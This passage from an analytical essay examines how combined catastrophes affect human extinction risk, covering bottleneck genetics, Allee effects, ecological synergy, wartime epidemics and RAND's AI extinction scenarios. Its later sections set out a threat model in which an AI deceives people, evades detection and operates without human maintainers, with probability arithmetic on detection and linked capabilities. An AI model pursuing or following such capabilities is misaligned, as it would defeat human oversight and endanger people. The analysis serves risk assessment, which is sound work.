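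Hu's team worked from the site frequency spectrum, a tally of how many gene variants occur once in a sample, how many occur twice, and so on. A population's past size affects this tally, so their program, FitCoal, searches for the size history whose predicted tally best matches the real one. The method's weakness is that quite different histories can produce nearly the same tally.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, argue that FitCoal inferred the wrong history. They noticed that Hu's team had found the bottleneck in African populations but not in others, although the two had the same ancestors until less than 100,000 years ago, so a crash 900,000 years ago should show up in both. They then simulated DNA from a history with only a mild decline, constructed so that its tally closely resembled the one for Hu's crash. Two other programs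 recovered roughly the mild decline from this DNA, but FitCoal inferred a sharp crash that wasn't in the simulated history. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, also found that Hu's model fits the data worse than a comparable one without the bottleneck.

The bottleneck's proponents replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They used ten billion simulations to check both FitCoal and mushi, the program Deng's team had used to construct the milder history. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched the benchmark in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi's estimates were off by a factor of about 100. In a simulated population that had gone through the crash, FitCoal detected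 it but mushi didn't. The team also reports no significant difference between African and non-African populations, which, if that holds, removes Deng's first objection.

Mushi's inaccuracy does count against a test that relied on it. But even if FitCoal can detect real crashes, that doesn't address Deng's complaint that it infers crashes that never happened. For now, 1,280 is a poor basis for a threshold.

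Other explanations of the same genetic patterns don't require a near-extinction. Brenna Henn, a geneticist at the University of California, Davis, told The New York Times (2023) that humans might have split into separate populations and later come together again. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* supports such a history, with two groups parting about 1.5 million years ago and mixing again about 290,000 years ago. This model fits the genomes much better than one with a single population that always interbred. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* gives an older estimate, in which the effective population size fell from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago. That still leaves nearly eight times as many breeding individuals as Hu's estimate. A much later bottleneck has stronger evidence. *Indigenous Arabs are descendants of the earliest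 split from ancient Eurasian populations* dates the low point in the ancestry of non-African people to about 60,000 years ago, and related methods give similar results.

Even an undisputed bottleneck would be weak evidence that a small population is safe. Human DNA shows only the bottlenecks that people survived, because groups that died out left no descendants. The survivors also knew how to live off the land, which most people today do not.

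### Why small groups dwindle

Allee effects, the disadvantages of being few, take their name from the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee. When they are strong, there is a size below which a group shrinks even though it has enough food. A simple model gives the growth of a group of N individuals as

growth per year = r × N × (N/A − 1) × (1 − N/K)

where r sets the pace, A is the critical size and K is the largest number the land can support. With an invented A of 200 and K of 10,000, a group of 250 grows and a group of 150 dwindles, although both have land to spare.

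In a human group, the causes would be fairly ordinary. Young adults might have only cousins to marry. The only midwife might die before training another, and a few injuries at harvest could leave too few people to bring in the crop. Chance also matters more in a small group. If only five children are born, there is a one in sixteen chance that all of them are the same sex, whereas with fifty births this practically never happens.

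Larger groups can die out because they lack or have lost the skills to survive. Rodriguez retells cases collected by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, including the Franklin expedition. More than 100 fit, trained and well-supplied explorers became stranded in the Arctic and slowly died because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow food, so the explorers are a better guide to what would happen to survivors from a city.

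Because of Allee effects, survivors' prospects depend on the size of their groups as well as their total number. Ten thousand people in one valley would be well above the invented threshold of 200, but if they were split into a hundred separate groups of 100, every group would be below it and would dwindle unless some of them merged. Rodriguez made a rough calculation for 800,000 survivors and concluded that groups would either stay large enough or find each other, if necessary across distances as large as England or Wales. One of her main doubts was whether they would want to, because survivors might avoid strangers for fear of infection. This seems a serious worry after a pandemic, because such caution might protect a group at first but later leave it too small to last.

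Having many groups is also a form of insurance, however. If each of k groups has a chance q of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

q^k

Rodriguez applied this to 8 million survivors and pessimistically assumed that each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction is only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45 percent, and with 8 groups of a million it is 92 percent. She doubts that the chance for such large groups could be as high as 99 percent, and most people would intuitively agree, since a million people is the population of a sizeable city.

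This result depends mostly on the assumption that the groups' fates are independent. If there is also a 5 percent chance of something that kills every group at once, such as a further collapse of the climate, the chance of extinction is at least 5 percent no matter how many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation would make her figures too low, but she expects most dangers to be local, since a drought in one region doesn't affect people in another.

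Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, before counting damage to infrastructure or climate. That is well above her genetic minimum of 100 to 1,000, because scattered groups would first have to survive bad harvests and other shocks. She calls her analysis a first step, and the range is a judgment.

### From death rates to survivors

With 8.2 billion people alive, a threat that kills 99.99 percent leaves 820,000 survivors, and one that kills 99 percent leaves 82 million. Both numbers are above every threshold mentioned so far. For a disease, these figures apply only if everyone is infected. If a hypothetical disease infected 90 percent of humanity and had a lethality (the share of infected people who die) of 99 percent, its mortality (the share of all people who die) would be 89.1 percent. About 890 million people would survive, most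 of them never infected.

Suppose now that threat A kills a share m1 of the population and threat B, acting alone, would kill a share m2. If surviving one says nothing about the chance of surviving the other, the number who survive both is

N × (1 − m1) × (1 − m2)

where N is the number of people at the start. If A and B each kill 99 percent, then A leaves 82 million people and B leaves 1 percent of those, or 820,000. Together they do as much as a single threat that kills 99.99 percent. This is the arithmetic behind RAND's remark that a pathogen paired with something else might need less lethality.

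The requirement falls slowly, though. The table shows what mortality A would need to leave the same 820,000 survivors, depending on how deadly B is. The numbers are not based on any real threat.

| Mortality of B | Mortality A needs |
|---|---|
| 0 percent (no second threat) | 99.99 percent |
| 50 percent | 99.98 percent |
| 90 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 99 percent | 99 percent |

If B killed half of humanity, an unprecedented disaster, it would lower the requirement for A by only one hundredth of a percentage point. To lower it substantially, B would have to be close to an extinction threat. Even in the last row, 820,000 people remain, and Rodriguez considers extinction fairly unlikely with about that many survivors.

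### Where the multiplication fails

The formula assumes that B kills the same share of A's survivors as it would of the whole population. That would be true if chance alone decided who survived each threat, independently of the other. But people often survive A for a reason that may also protect them from B.

Suppose that 0.1 percent of people are out of reach of both A and B. That is 8.2 million people, and they survive however lethal either threat is. If s is the share out of reach, and m1 and m2 are now the death rates among everyone else, the number of survivors is

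N × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − m1) × (1 − m2)]

With s at 0.1 percent and both death rates at 99 percent, about 9 million people survive. About 8.2 million of them were never at risk, and the other 820,000 survived both A and B. If A and B were perfectly lethal, those 820,000 would also die, but the 8.2 million would still survive, so extra lethality makes little difference once a protected group exists.

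An analyst could easily miss such a group. Each threat in this example kills 98.9 percent of all people on its own, and the analyst can't tell from that figure that some of the survivors are the same people both times. Multiplying the two survival rates gives about 990,000 survivors, roughly a ninth of the true number.

The error can also run the other way. If B happens to be deadliest exactly where A fails, the two together kill more people than the formula predicts. For any two death rates in the whole population, the share who survive both lies between these limits:

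- at least 1 − m1 − m2, or zero if that is negative
- at most the smaller of 1 − m1 and 1 − m2

Suppose two hypothetical threats, A and B, each kill 60 percent of people. If they spare the same people, 40 percent survive both. If survival is independent, 16 percent do. If B kills everyone whom A spares, nobody survives. Because the death rates are the same in all three cases, an analyst cannot determine which case applies without knowing who survives each threat and why.

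As in the example of the hundred villages, the second threat has to reach the people whom the first one misses. The formula also shows that the combination fails if even a very small share of people would survive both threats. One person in a thousand, in a world of 8.2 billion, is 8.2 million people, the population of a large city.

### What lower lethality does to RAND's example

A pandemic leaves two kinds of survivors. Some people catch the disease and recover, or are resistant to it, and they would live in nearly every country. Others are never exposed because they live in isolated communities. Because lethality affects only people who catch the disease, lowering it adds survivors all over the world without changing the number in isolated communities.

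A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave 820,000 survivors. At 99 percent mortality there would be 82 million, and at 90 percent there would be 820 million. A lower mortality requirement is therefore easier for the pathogen to meet only because the nuclear weapons, the second threat in RAND's example, would have to kill more people in more places.

Nuclear weapons are badly suited to killing the survivors of a pandemic. According to RAND, people live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, and a pandemic would not bring the survivors closer together. The sentence quoted in The Sociable refers to launching weapons at "any surviving human population centers". That leaves out people on farms, on small islands and in villages far from any city, who also have the best chance of avoiding infection. Their remoteness protects them from both threats, so they belong in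 the share s that no increase in lethality can affect.

The overlap is not complete, because nuclear war also kills through cold and hunger, which reach much further than the explosions. A community that escaped the disease could still lose its harvests. But in the famine models, some regions still produce food after the largest war. For the combination to cause extinction, the cold would have to kill everyone in the communities that had avoided infection, wherever they were, and RAND's example does not establish that it would.

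RAND does not really claim otherwise, since Vermeer writes that full extinction would require further action after society began to collapse. An adversary that pairs a disease with nuclear weapons no longer needs a pathogen that kills nearly everyone it infects, but it still needs a way to find and kill people who live far apart and may be hiding. The sentence about 99 percent is correct about lethality, but it does not show how difficult it would be to cause extinction.

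Rodriguez considered a case similar to RAND's, in which a severe nuclear winter or an asteroid impact, together with biological weapons, kills 99.99 percent of humanity and badly damages infrastructure. She still thought it fairly unlikely that the 800,000 survivors would die out within about a generation. She expected further shocks to reduce their number, probably to tens of thousands, but said she was unsure. Her estimate supports the view that killing almost everyone is a different task from killing everyone, though tens of thousands is close to the range where she thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival.

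### The next catastrophe

RAND's second claim, that even a viable population might die in the next natural catastrophe, is a good reply to counting survivors. If the claim is right, the adversary could cause extinction without reaching everyone, provided the survivors were still too weak to withstand such a catastrophe when it came.

The definition of a minimum viable population already allows for some of this. A population is viable only if its risk of extinction over a stated period is low, and simulations like those for the freshwater fishes include runs of bad years. Survivors who would probably die in the next ordinary drought therefore don't count as a viable population. RAND's point must be about rarer and larger disasters, or about a longer period than an analyst chose.

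How much the survivors' weakness matters depends on how long it lasts. Suppose they face a one in a thousand chance each year of a disaster that would kill them all. Their chance of extinction is about 5 percent over 50 years and 63 percent over a thousand years. They would therefore probably survive if they recovered quickly, but probably not if they stagnated for a thousand years.

The real annual risk is unknown, but prehistory can help us estimate it. The upper limit of one in 14,000 a year for natural extinction comes from a time when people mostly lived in small bands without modern technology. If survivors were as robust as those bands, their risk of natural extinction over a thousand years would be below 7 percent. In some ways they would be better off, because they would have tools, books and, for a while, leftover stores. Rodriguez calls the time before these stores run out the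 "grace period" and thinks it might last one to ten years after a milder collapse.

In other ways they would be worse off than any hunter-gatherer. There might be fewer of them, most would be new to the work, and in RAND's example the climate would be damaged and the disease might still be around. The prehistoric record therefore gives no upper limit for them. Nor do Rodriguez's estimates, because she deliberately left out a second catastrophe and the possibility of centuries of stagnation. According to The Sociable, RAND's team also accepted that pockets of people might survive, grow used to harsh conditions and start again. Those survivors could be capable of rebuilding and still be unlucky in the decades before they had done so.

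## Checking whether the threats reinforce or weaken each other

Multiplying survival rates assumes that each threat stays as deadly as it would be alone. But one threat can make people more vulnerable to another, as when hunger weakens resistance to infection, or it can make the other less deadly. Hardly anyone has studied this for human extinction, so much of the evidence comes from ecologists, who study how pollution, hunting, heat and other stressors act together on animals and plants. They call a joint effect additive if it equals the sum of the separate effects, synergistic if it is larger than the separate effects would predict, and antagonistic if it is smaller.

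These definitions don't specify how to predict the combined effect, and the choice of method can reverse the conclusion. Suppose threat A alone kills 40 of 100 people, threat B alone kills 50, and the two together kill 80. The table applies the three baselines that Morris, Loewen and colleagues (2022) compared in *Local stressors mask the effects of warming in freshwater ecosystems*.

| Baseline | Assumption | Predicted deaths | Verdict on 80 deaths |
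|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | The separate death tolls add up | 40 + 50 = 90 | Antagonistic |
| Independence | Surviving A says nothing about surviving B | 100 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 70 | Synergistic |
| Dominance | The stronger threat overrides the weaker | 50 | Synergistic |

For deaths, simple addition is correct only if nobody is vulnerable to both threats. It also breaks down for severe threats, since two that each kill 60 percent would together kill 120 percent. Cedergreen, Pedersen and Fredensborg (2023), in *Quantifying synergistic interactions*, therefore use independence, which ecologists call the multiplicative model. Piggott, Townsend and Matthaei (2015), in *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors*, prefer addition, partly because it matches the statistical tests that ecologists usually run. That is a reasonable choice for measurements such as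 growth, but for human deaths independence makes more sense. A ratio measures how far the outcome departs from it:

Q = share who survive both / (share who survive A × share who survive B)

Below 1, Q indicates synergy, and above 1, antagonism. In the example, Q is 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.67.

Counting survivors instead of deaths makes a large difference when threats are very lethal. In the earlier example, two independent threats that each killed 99 percent left 820,000 survivors, a joint death rate of 99.99 percent. If the two together killed 99.9 percent instead, the death rate would be only 0.09 percentage points below the prediction, a difference few experiments could detect. But 8.2 million people would survive, ten times the prediction, so Q would be 10. The cause cannot be determined from Q alone, because Q also rises above 1 when the same people are out of reach of both threats,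 even if neither threat affects the other.

### Evidence from other species

Conservation biologists have good reasons to expect threats to reinforce each other. Brook, Sodhi and Bradshaw (2008), in *Synergies among extinction drivers under global change*, argued that the threat that first shrinks a population is often not the one that wipes it out. Clearing part of a forest kills some animals directly. It also dries out the remaining forest, which makes fires more likely, and logging trails give hunters access to the interior. Near the new edge, tree damage and mortality can be three times as high as deeper inside. Brook and colleagues concluded that most species are at greater risk than studies of single threats suggest.

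One of their main examples is disputed. In the highlands of Costa Rica, 20 of 50 frog and toad species disappeared after their populations crashed in the late 1980s. Brook and colleagues cited research attributing the losses to a combination of warming and a fungal disease. Jason Rohr and other ecologists objected in 2008 that the link to warming was only a correlation, and that regional beer and banana production predicted the extinctions better.

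Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers can apply each threat separately. In *Experimental simulations about the effects of overexploitation and habitat fragmentation*, Mora, Metzger and colleagues (2007) exposed populations of rotifers, which are microscopic aquatic animals, to warming, harvesting (the repeated removal of animals) and habitat fragmentation, separately and together. Each threat alone caused a similar decline. Fragmentation and harvesting together had an additive effect, but each made populations less able to withstand warming and had a synergistic effect when combined with it. Populations facing all three threats declined up to 50 times faster than those facing only one.

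Whether the threats reinforced each other therefore depended on which ones were combined, even in one species in one laboratory. The figure of 50 does not transfer well to humans. Rotifers cannot leave, store grain for a bad year or see what is coming, and Brook and colleagues warn that such experiments are difficult to extrapolate to the wider world. The mechanism is more plausible for humans. Newcomers help a shrinking population to recover, and fragmentation keeps them out. An isolated community would face the same problem, because the separation that protects it from infection also keeps newcomers out.

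Unlike most endangered species, humans also live almost everywhere. According to Brook's review, widespread species go extinct less often because a disaster seldom strikes their whole range. Fossils of marine animals suggest that this protection is weakest in mass extinctions, which are the closest comparison for a global catastrophe.

### How often stressors prove synergistic

A single experiment cannot show how common synergy is, so several teams have pooled the results of many.

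| Review | Experiments pooled | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piggott and colleagues | 170 studies of marine and coastal life | Simple addition | 31 percent synergistic, 26 percent additive, 43 percent antagonistic |
| Morris and colleagues | 296 pairings of warming with another stressor in fresh water | All three | Dominance was most accurate in 52 percent, addition and independence in 23 percent each |
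| Cedergreen and colleagues | 1,064 pairings of a chemical with a parasite in insects and related animals | Independence | 77 percent synergistic |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Cedergreen and colleagues found that deaths exceeded the prediction by an average of 13 percentage points, but the average excess disappeared when they used simple addition on the same data. Much of the synergy therefore came from their choice of baseline, though they had good reasons for it.

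Their data also favoured synergy in other ways. About 86 percent of the pairings involved pests, and researchers often ran the experiments hoping that a parasite and a chemical would kill more pests together. Four publications supplied 41 percent of the data. If an experiment recorded deaths at several times, Cedergreen's team used the count that differed most from the prediction. They cautioned that far fewer than 77 percent of the pairings would count as synergistic if they allowed for measurement error.

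They found synergy more often when even the untreated animals were doing badly, which suggests that people already short of food or shelter might be especially vulnerable to a second threat. But they found it less often when each stressor was already very harmful, because deaths cannot exceed 100 percent, and an extinction threat is by definition close to that limit.

Piggott and colleagues reclassified 170 studies that a team led by Caitlin Crain had collected in 2008. Crain's team had counted 36 percent as synergistic and 38 percent as antagonistic. The numbers changed because Piggott's team used different rules, mainly for pairs in which one stressor helped and the other did harm. The 70 pairs in which both did harm are more relevant here. About half of them had a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and about a quarter had a larger one.

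The data from Morris and colleagues give some support to dominance, since the stronger stressor alone was often the best guide to the joint effect. This is plausible, because a weak threat adds little if a strong one has already killed the same individuals. However, all three predictors were rather poor, as 77 percent of the results fell outside the range of their predictions, 42 percent below it and 35 percent above. Many of the experiments also measured growth or abundance instead of deaths.

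Côté, Darling and Brown (2016), in *Interactions among ecosystem stressors and their importance in conservation*, reviewed four decades of ecological research and concluded that synergy is not the most common kind of interaction. The way two stressors interact may also depend on their levels. *Tipping point arises earlier under a multiple-stressor scenario* describes an ecosystem in which excess nutrients and salt water acted synergistically when nutrient levels were fairly low, but antagonistically when they were higher. We therefore cannot use an average across hundreds of experiments on insects or algae to predict what a particular pair of threats would do to people, but it does show that synergy is not a safe assumption.

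### Mass extinctions and the press-pulse theory

The fossil record offers evidence on a larger scale. In 2008, the geoscientist Nan Crystal Arens and her colleague Ian West proposed a general theory of mass extinctions in *Press-pulse*. A press is a disturbance that strains ecosystems for many generations, such as a long series of volcanic eruptions or a change in climate. A pulse is a sudden disturbance that kills widely, such as an asteroid impact. Arens and West argued that the greatest extinctions require both.

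They tested this on 73 intervals from roughly the past 250 million years, comparing the percentage of genera (groups of related species) that died out in each. High extinction was significantly more common in intervals with both huge eruptions and an impact, but not in those with only one of the two. The size of the eruptions made no difference, and the size of the crater mattered only if there were also eruptions. An earlier version, *Press/Pulse* (2006), found the same pattern in marine animals over a longer period.

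If this is right, eruptions and impacts reinforced each other strongly, because they had little measurable effect alone but were very destructive together. But with 73 intervals in 250 million years, the average interval lasted more than three million years. An eruption and an impact could therefore count as coinciding even if they were a million years apart, which is much too long for one to weaken the victims of the other.

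Some of the worst extinctions also fit the theory badly. Gizmodo's *Scientists Explain How to Cause a Mass Extinction* points out that the largest, at the end of the Permian period, followed enormous eruptions in Siberia, but no impact is known from that time. Arens and West acknowledged that volcanoes and impacts cannot explain every case, and they also counted other sudden events as pulses, such as oxygen-poor water spreading through the sea. Their broader definition lets the theory cover more extinctions but makes it harder to test, since geologists can find some sudden event near most extinctions.

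The asteroid impact and the volcanic eruptions in India around the time the dinosaurs went extinct may have partly cancelled each other out. Alessandro Chiarenza and colleagues simulated the climate of that time in 2020. In their models, the darkness and cold after the impact were enough to destroy the dinosaurs' habitat, and carbon dioxide from the volcanoes made the cold less severe. If the models are right, the extinction is a weaker example of disasters reinforcing each other than it appears.

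The theory is weak evidence about humans either way, because it concerns the share of genera lost over millions of years. Extinction as defined here means the loss of a single species, and humans can light fires and store food when the sky goes dark.

### War, hunger and disease in history

The strongest evidence from people on how the threats interact concerns hunger and infection. In a 1968 review for the World Health Organization, Nevin Scrimshaw, Carl Taylor and John Gordon found that malnourished people usually resist infection less well, and that infections worsen malnutrition by reducing appetite and draining the body of nutrients. They also found exceptions, which they called antagonistic, in which malnutrition slowed an infection. In 1995 David Pelletier and colleagues estimated that malnutrition, by making infections deadlier, contributed to 56 percent of young children's deaths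 in 53 developing countries.

War makes both problems worse because it crowds people together, drives them from their homes and destroys farms and hospitals. Typhus broke out among soldiers, refugees and prisoners in Serbia in the winter of 1914 to 1915. It killed more than 150,000 people within about six months, including around a third of the country's doctors. In Russia, armies and hungry refugees carried typhus across the country by train during the civil war. The disease killed perhaps two to three million people, and the famine of 1921 and 1922 killed around five million more.

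The Serbian epidemic, which the war had helped to cause, also interrupted the war. Hans Zinsser, an American bacteriologist who worked in Serbia in 1915, wrote that the Austrian army put off its next invasion because it feared the disease.

Even in well-studied wars, it is hard to estimate how many deaths the combination caused. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo and its aftermath led to 5.4 million excess deaths between 1998 and 2007, most of them from disease and malnutrition. The Human Security Report Project, a Canadian research group, objected that the Committee had assumed too low a peacetime death rate. As in the ecological studies, the result depended largely on this baseline. A higher rate reduced the estimated toll for the later part of the period from 2.8 million to around 0.9 million.

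The worst known case is the European conquest of the Americas. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that around 60 million people lived there in 1492, and that the population had fallen by about 90 percent by 1600. New diseases arrived together with war, forced labour, displacement and hunger. Historians disagree about how much each contributed, but few think that disease would have killed so many on its own. Some peoples disappeared completely. This is probably the strongest historical reason to take combined threats seriously, but about six million people were still alive after a century of these disasters, so a combination would have to be far deadlier to cause human extinction.

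Hunger and war do not always lead to epidemics. The Dutch famine of 1944 to 1945 killed around 20,000 people, but there was no major epidemic. The economic historians Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda found that in older famines, such as Ireland's in the 1840s, infections killed far more people than starvation did. In famines where people had clean water and understood how diseases spread, starvation was the main cause of death.

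In the Warsaw Ghetto, the German occupiers crowded more than 400,000 people together with very little food. Typhus spread in 1941, but cases fell sharply that autumn, when doctors expected them to rise. Lewi Stone and colleagues modelled the epidemic in 2020 and concluded that the inhabitants had probably stopped it themselves through hygiene lessons, isolation of the sick and other public health work. The Germans murdered most of the inhabitants the following year. The inhabitants' success against typhus shows how much organised people can do under terrible conditions, which experiments on insects cannot show.

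Threats probably reinforce each other less often than historical cases suggest, because a war that leads to an epidemic attracts more attention than one that does not. But the effects of a global catastrophe may be worse than these cases suggest, because survivors could not count on outside help like the foreign doctors Serbia received or the American grain sent to Russia.

### What physicians expected after a nuclear war

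In the early 1980s, physicians applied this experience to nuclear war. Herbert Abrams, a radiologist at Harvard, and William von Kaenel described the likely spread of infection among survivors in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1981. Radiation damages the bone marrow, which produces the cells that fight infection. Burns and wounds let microbes into the body. Survivors would also be hungry, short of antibiotics and crowded into shelters without proper sanitation. The laboratories and health departments that detect outbreaks would no longer function. The British Medical Association concluded in 1983 that a single one-megaton bomb would injure more people than Britain's health service could treat.

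Each of these factors is well established separately, so the physicians had good reason to expect that infections would kill many of the injured. But they could not test the combined effect, and the evidence from Hiroshima is hard to interpret. When radiation gave patients there bloody diarrhoea, Michihiko Hachiya, who ran a hospital in the city, at first suspected dysentery and set up an isolation ward.

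The physicians were also mainly describing the countries under attack. Someone on a farm in New Zealand would not have burns or a high dose of radiation and probably would not be living in a crowded shelter. Nuclear winter could still leave that person hungry, which would increase the danger from infection. But most of the synergies that Abrams and von Kaenel described would affect people near the explosions, who would already be the least likely to survive.

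### Where the threats conflict

The three threats in RAND's study also hinder one another. Soot from burning cities cools the planet, whereas greenhouse gases warm it. If, hypothetically, soot cooled a region by 8 °C and greenhouse gases warmed it by 5 °C, the region would be roughly 3 °C colder than before, a smaller change than either would cause alone. The net effect on harvests could be better or worse than this subtraction suggests, because warmer air does not bring back the sunlight that crops need, and both soot and greenhouse gases disturb rainfall. A claim that the two reinforce each other would therefore need to be supported by a model.

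A pandemic depends on contact between people, and a war that destroys airports, ships and fuel supplies would reduce contact over long distances. In a simple model, the average number of people whom each infected person infects is

R = c × p × d

where c is the number of contacts per day, p is the chance of infection per contact and d is the number of days a person stays infectious. With invented values of 10 contacts, a 5 percent chance and 6 days, R is 3 and the disease spreads quickly. With 3 contacts a day, R is 0.9 and the outbreak dies out.

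Travel restrictions during COVID-19 had a more modest effect. Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated in 2020 that closing Wuhan delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, because infected people had already left, but reduced the number of cases reaching other countries by nearly 80 percent for a few weeks. War can also increase contact, as it did among refugees on Russian trains. A collapse of travel would therefore do little to protect a crowded camp but could do much to protect an island across an ocean, where the people most likely to survive a pandemic live.

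Deliberate warming requires an enormous industry, which both of the other threats would disrupt. A severe pandemic would kill or scatter the workers, and a nuclear war would destroy power stations and ports. Even COVID-19, which killed well under 1 percent of the world's population, reduced global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels by about 5 percent in 2020. A disaster that killed most of humanity would nearly halt large-scale chemical production.

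## Judging what a combination demands of the adversary

Counting survivors does not reveal conflicts like the one between deliberate warming and the other two threats, because they concern what the adversary has to do, not how many people each threat would kill. The RAND team listed what an AI would need in order to be a true extinction threat in any of its three scenarios. According to The Sociable, there are four requirements:

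- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as factories that run on software
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep working without human maintainers

Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that the project would fail if the AI lacked any one of these. He also thought it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. A human adversary needs much the same things. Its members don't need maintainers, but they would have to stay alive and organised while society collapsed.

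### The four capabilities in a combination

Combining threats does not give an adversary the objective of causing extinction. RAND's team argued that nobody could overheat the planet unintentionally, because of the scale of the work and the need to hide it. This argument would be weaker if a second threat reduced the scale required, since people do cause smaller disasters by accident. An adversary could also exploit a disaster it had not caused, but it would have to wait for one and would still need the objective for its own part.

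Combining methods could make it easier or harder for the adversary to get the control over physical systems that it needs. Each method may need less equipment, but the adversary needs more kinds of it. Suppose method A requires 100 sites when used alone and 40 when paired with method B, which requires 10 sites of another type. The total falls from 100 to 50, but the adversary now has to get into two industries with different experts, suppliers and security rules. The combination helps the adversary if the main difficulty is building up capacity, but hurts if it is getting access, because the first industry is as difficult to enter as before and the adversary must also enter the second.

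The second industry would be less of a problem for an adversary with a general means of acting on the world. According to The Sociable, RAND's team thought that an AI in the pathogen scenario would need either human helpers or generally capable robots, and such robots could work in more than one industry. A separate RAND paper on robotics and advanced AI warns that millions of robots might be only a software update away from "embodying AI-enabled adversaries". According to that paper, the benefits of robots are likely to outweigh the risks in most settings, and existing security practices could help if people apply them properly.

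Avoiding detection probably becomes harder. If there are n operations, and each has a chance d that somebody notices it, independently of the others, the chance that somebody notices at least one is

1 − (1 − d)^n

With an invented d of 30 percent, this gives 51 percent for two operations and 65.7 percent for three. A combination might lower d by making each operation smaller, but d would have to fall to about 11 percent for each of the three operations to bring the overall chance back to 30 percent. Some operations would still be far too large for that. If a second threat cut the gas needed for deliberate warming to a tenth, the release would still be around 1,500 times the extra CFC-11 that monitors detected.

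The authorities may notice an operation and still fail to stop it. If they stopped half of the operations they noticed, they would have about a 39 percent chance of stopping at least one of the three, which would defeat the plan if the adversary needs all three. More operations also require more helpers, any of whom may refuse, talk or make a mistake.

A combination seems most likely to make the fourth capability, working without human maintainers, harder to achieve. An AI needs electricity, computer chips and repairs, and every additional threat damages the systems that provide them. RAND's team already expected this infrastructure to fail in the pathogen scenario alone. A combination would ease the requirement only if it left no survivors to pursue, which is unlikely if neither threat can reach even a small share of people.

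### Backups and necessary parts

An adversary might use several methods as backups, where any one of them would be enough, or as necessary parts, where all of them have to work. Suppose that each of three methods has a 10 percent chance of working, independently of the others. These chances are invented. If the methods are backups, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent

If all three are necessary, the chance is

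0.1³ = 0.1 percent

The three methods are therefore 271 times as likely to succeed when any one is enough as when all three must work. If any two would be enough, the chance is 2.8 percent.

The threats in a combined scenario are always necessary parts, because by definition none of them would cause extinction alone. RAND's pairing of a pathogen with nuclear weapons is one example. The claim in The Sociable that combining the scenarios would raise the probability of extinction is correct for backups, as long as trying one does not undermine another, but for necessary parts only if the combination makes each part much easier.

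How much easier can be calculated. Let p be the chance that a single method works alone, and q the chance that each of n equally difficult, independent parts works. The combination is more likely to succeed than the single method only if

q > p^(1/n)

If p is 1 percent, two equally likely parts must each have more than a 10 percent chance of succeeding, and three must each have more than about a 22 percent chance. In RAND's example, lowering the lethality requirement would have to make the pathogen about ten times as likely to do its part, and the nuclear weapons would need a similar chance of doing theirs. One part can be less likely to succeed if the other is more likely, as long as the product of their chances exceeds 1 percent.

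Backups also have drawbacks. An adversary with limited money and staff has to divide them, so each of three methods may get less attention than a single method would. If splitting the effort cut each method's chance of success from 10 percent to 3 percent, at least one of the three would succeed 8.7 percent of the time, slightly less than the 10 percent for a single method. A failed attempt may also make people more alert, which makes the next attempt harder.

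### When the chances are linked

All of these figures assume that success with one method is independent of success with another. That is doubtful if a single adversary uses every method, because the skills that help with one may help with the rest.

Suppose one adversary in ten is very capable and succeeds with each method 55 percent of the time, while the others succeed 5 percent of the time. The average for each method is still 10 percent. The table compares this case with full independence and with the opposite extreme, in which the methods either all work or all fail.

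| Methods that have to work | Independent | Partly linked | Fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1 percent | 21.9 percent | 10 percent |
| Any two of three | 2.8 percent | 6.4 percent | 10 percent |
| All three | 0.1 percent | 1.7 percent | 10 percent |

If the methods' chances of success are linked, a backup is less useful, because an adversary that has failed once will probably fail again. When a plan needs every part to work, the same link makes success more likely, because an adversary that has managed the first part is probably capable. In the partly linked case, learning that the first method had worked should raise the estimate for the second from 10 percent to 32.5 percent.

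This matters particularly for AI. A human group would need different experts for each method, and skill in one is little evidence of skill in the others. An AI that had mastered one technical field might well have mastered several, so multiplying small chances together could make it look much safer than it is. But treating the chances as fully linked is also unrealistic, because some failures, such as a machine breaking down or the wind changing, have little to do with the adversary's intelligence.

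Detection can be linked in the same way, because an adversary that is good at hiding one operation may be good at hiding them all. Suppose people have a 30 percent chance of noticing each of three operations. Their chance of noticing at least one is 65.7 percent if the detections are independent, but 30 percent if they notice either all of them or none. But investigators who find one operation may start looking for others, which doesn't affect whether they find the first but could deprive the adversary of its backups.

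### Human groups that sought mass destruction

Some people have wanted a disaster of this size but lacked the ability to cause it. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) defines its title term as violence by non-state groups or individuals that might destroy humanity or cause civilisation to collapse globally. Its best-known case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Asahara Shoko, believed that he had to bring on the apocalypse and would emerge from it as a new Christ. The cult turned to violence after it failed to win seats in parliament. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured thousands.

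*Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, a shorter Irregular Warfare Initiative article by the same two researchers, says that Aum hoped to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and that its ambitions often exceeded its capability. The cult pursued several methods without getting anywhere near its goal. These methods look more like backups than parts of a combination, since the war was supposed to cause most of the destruction.

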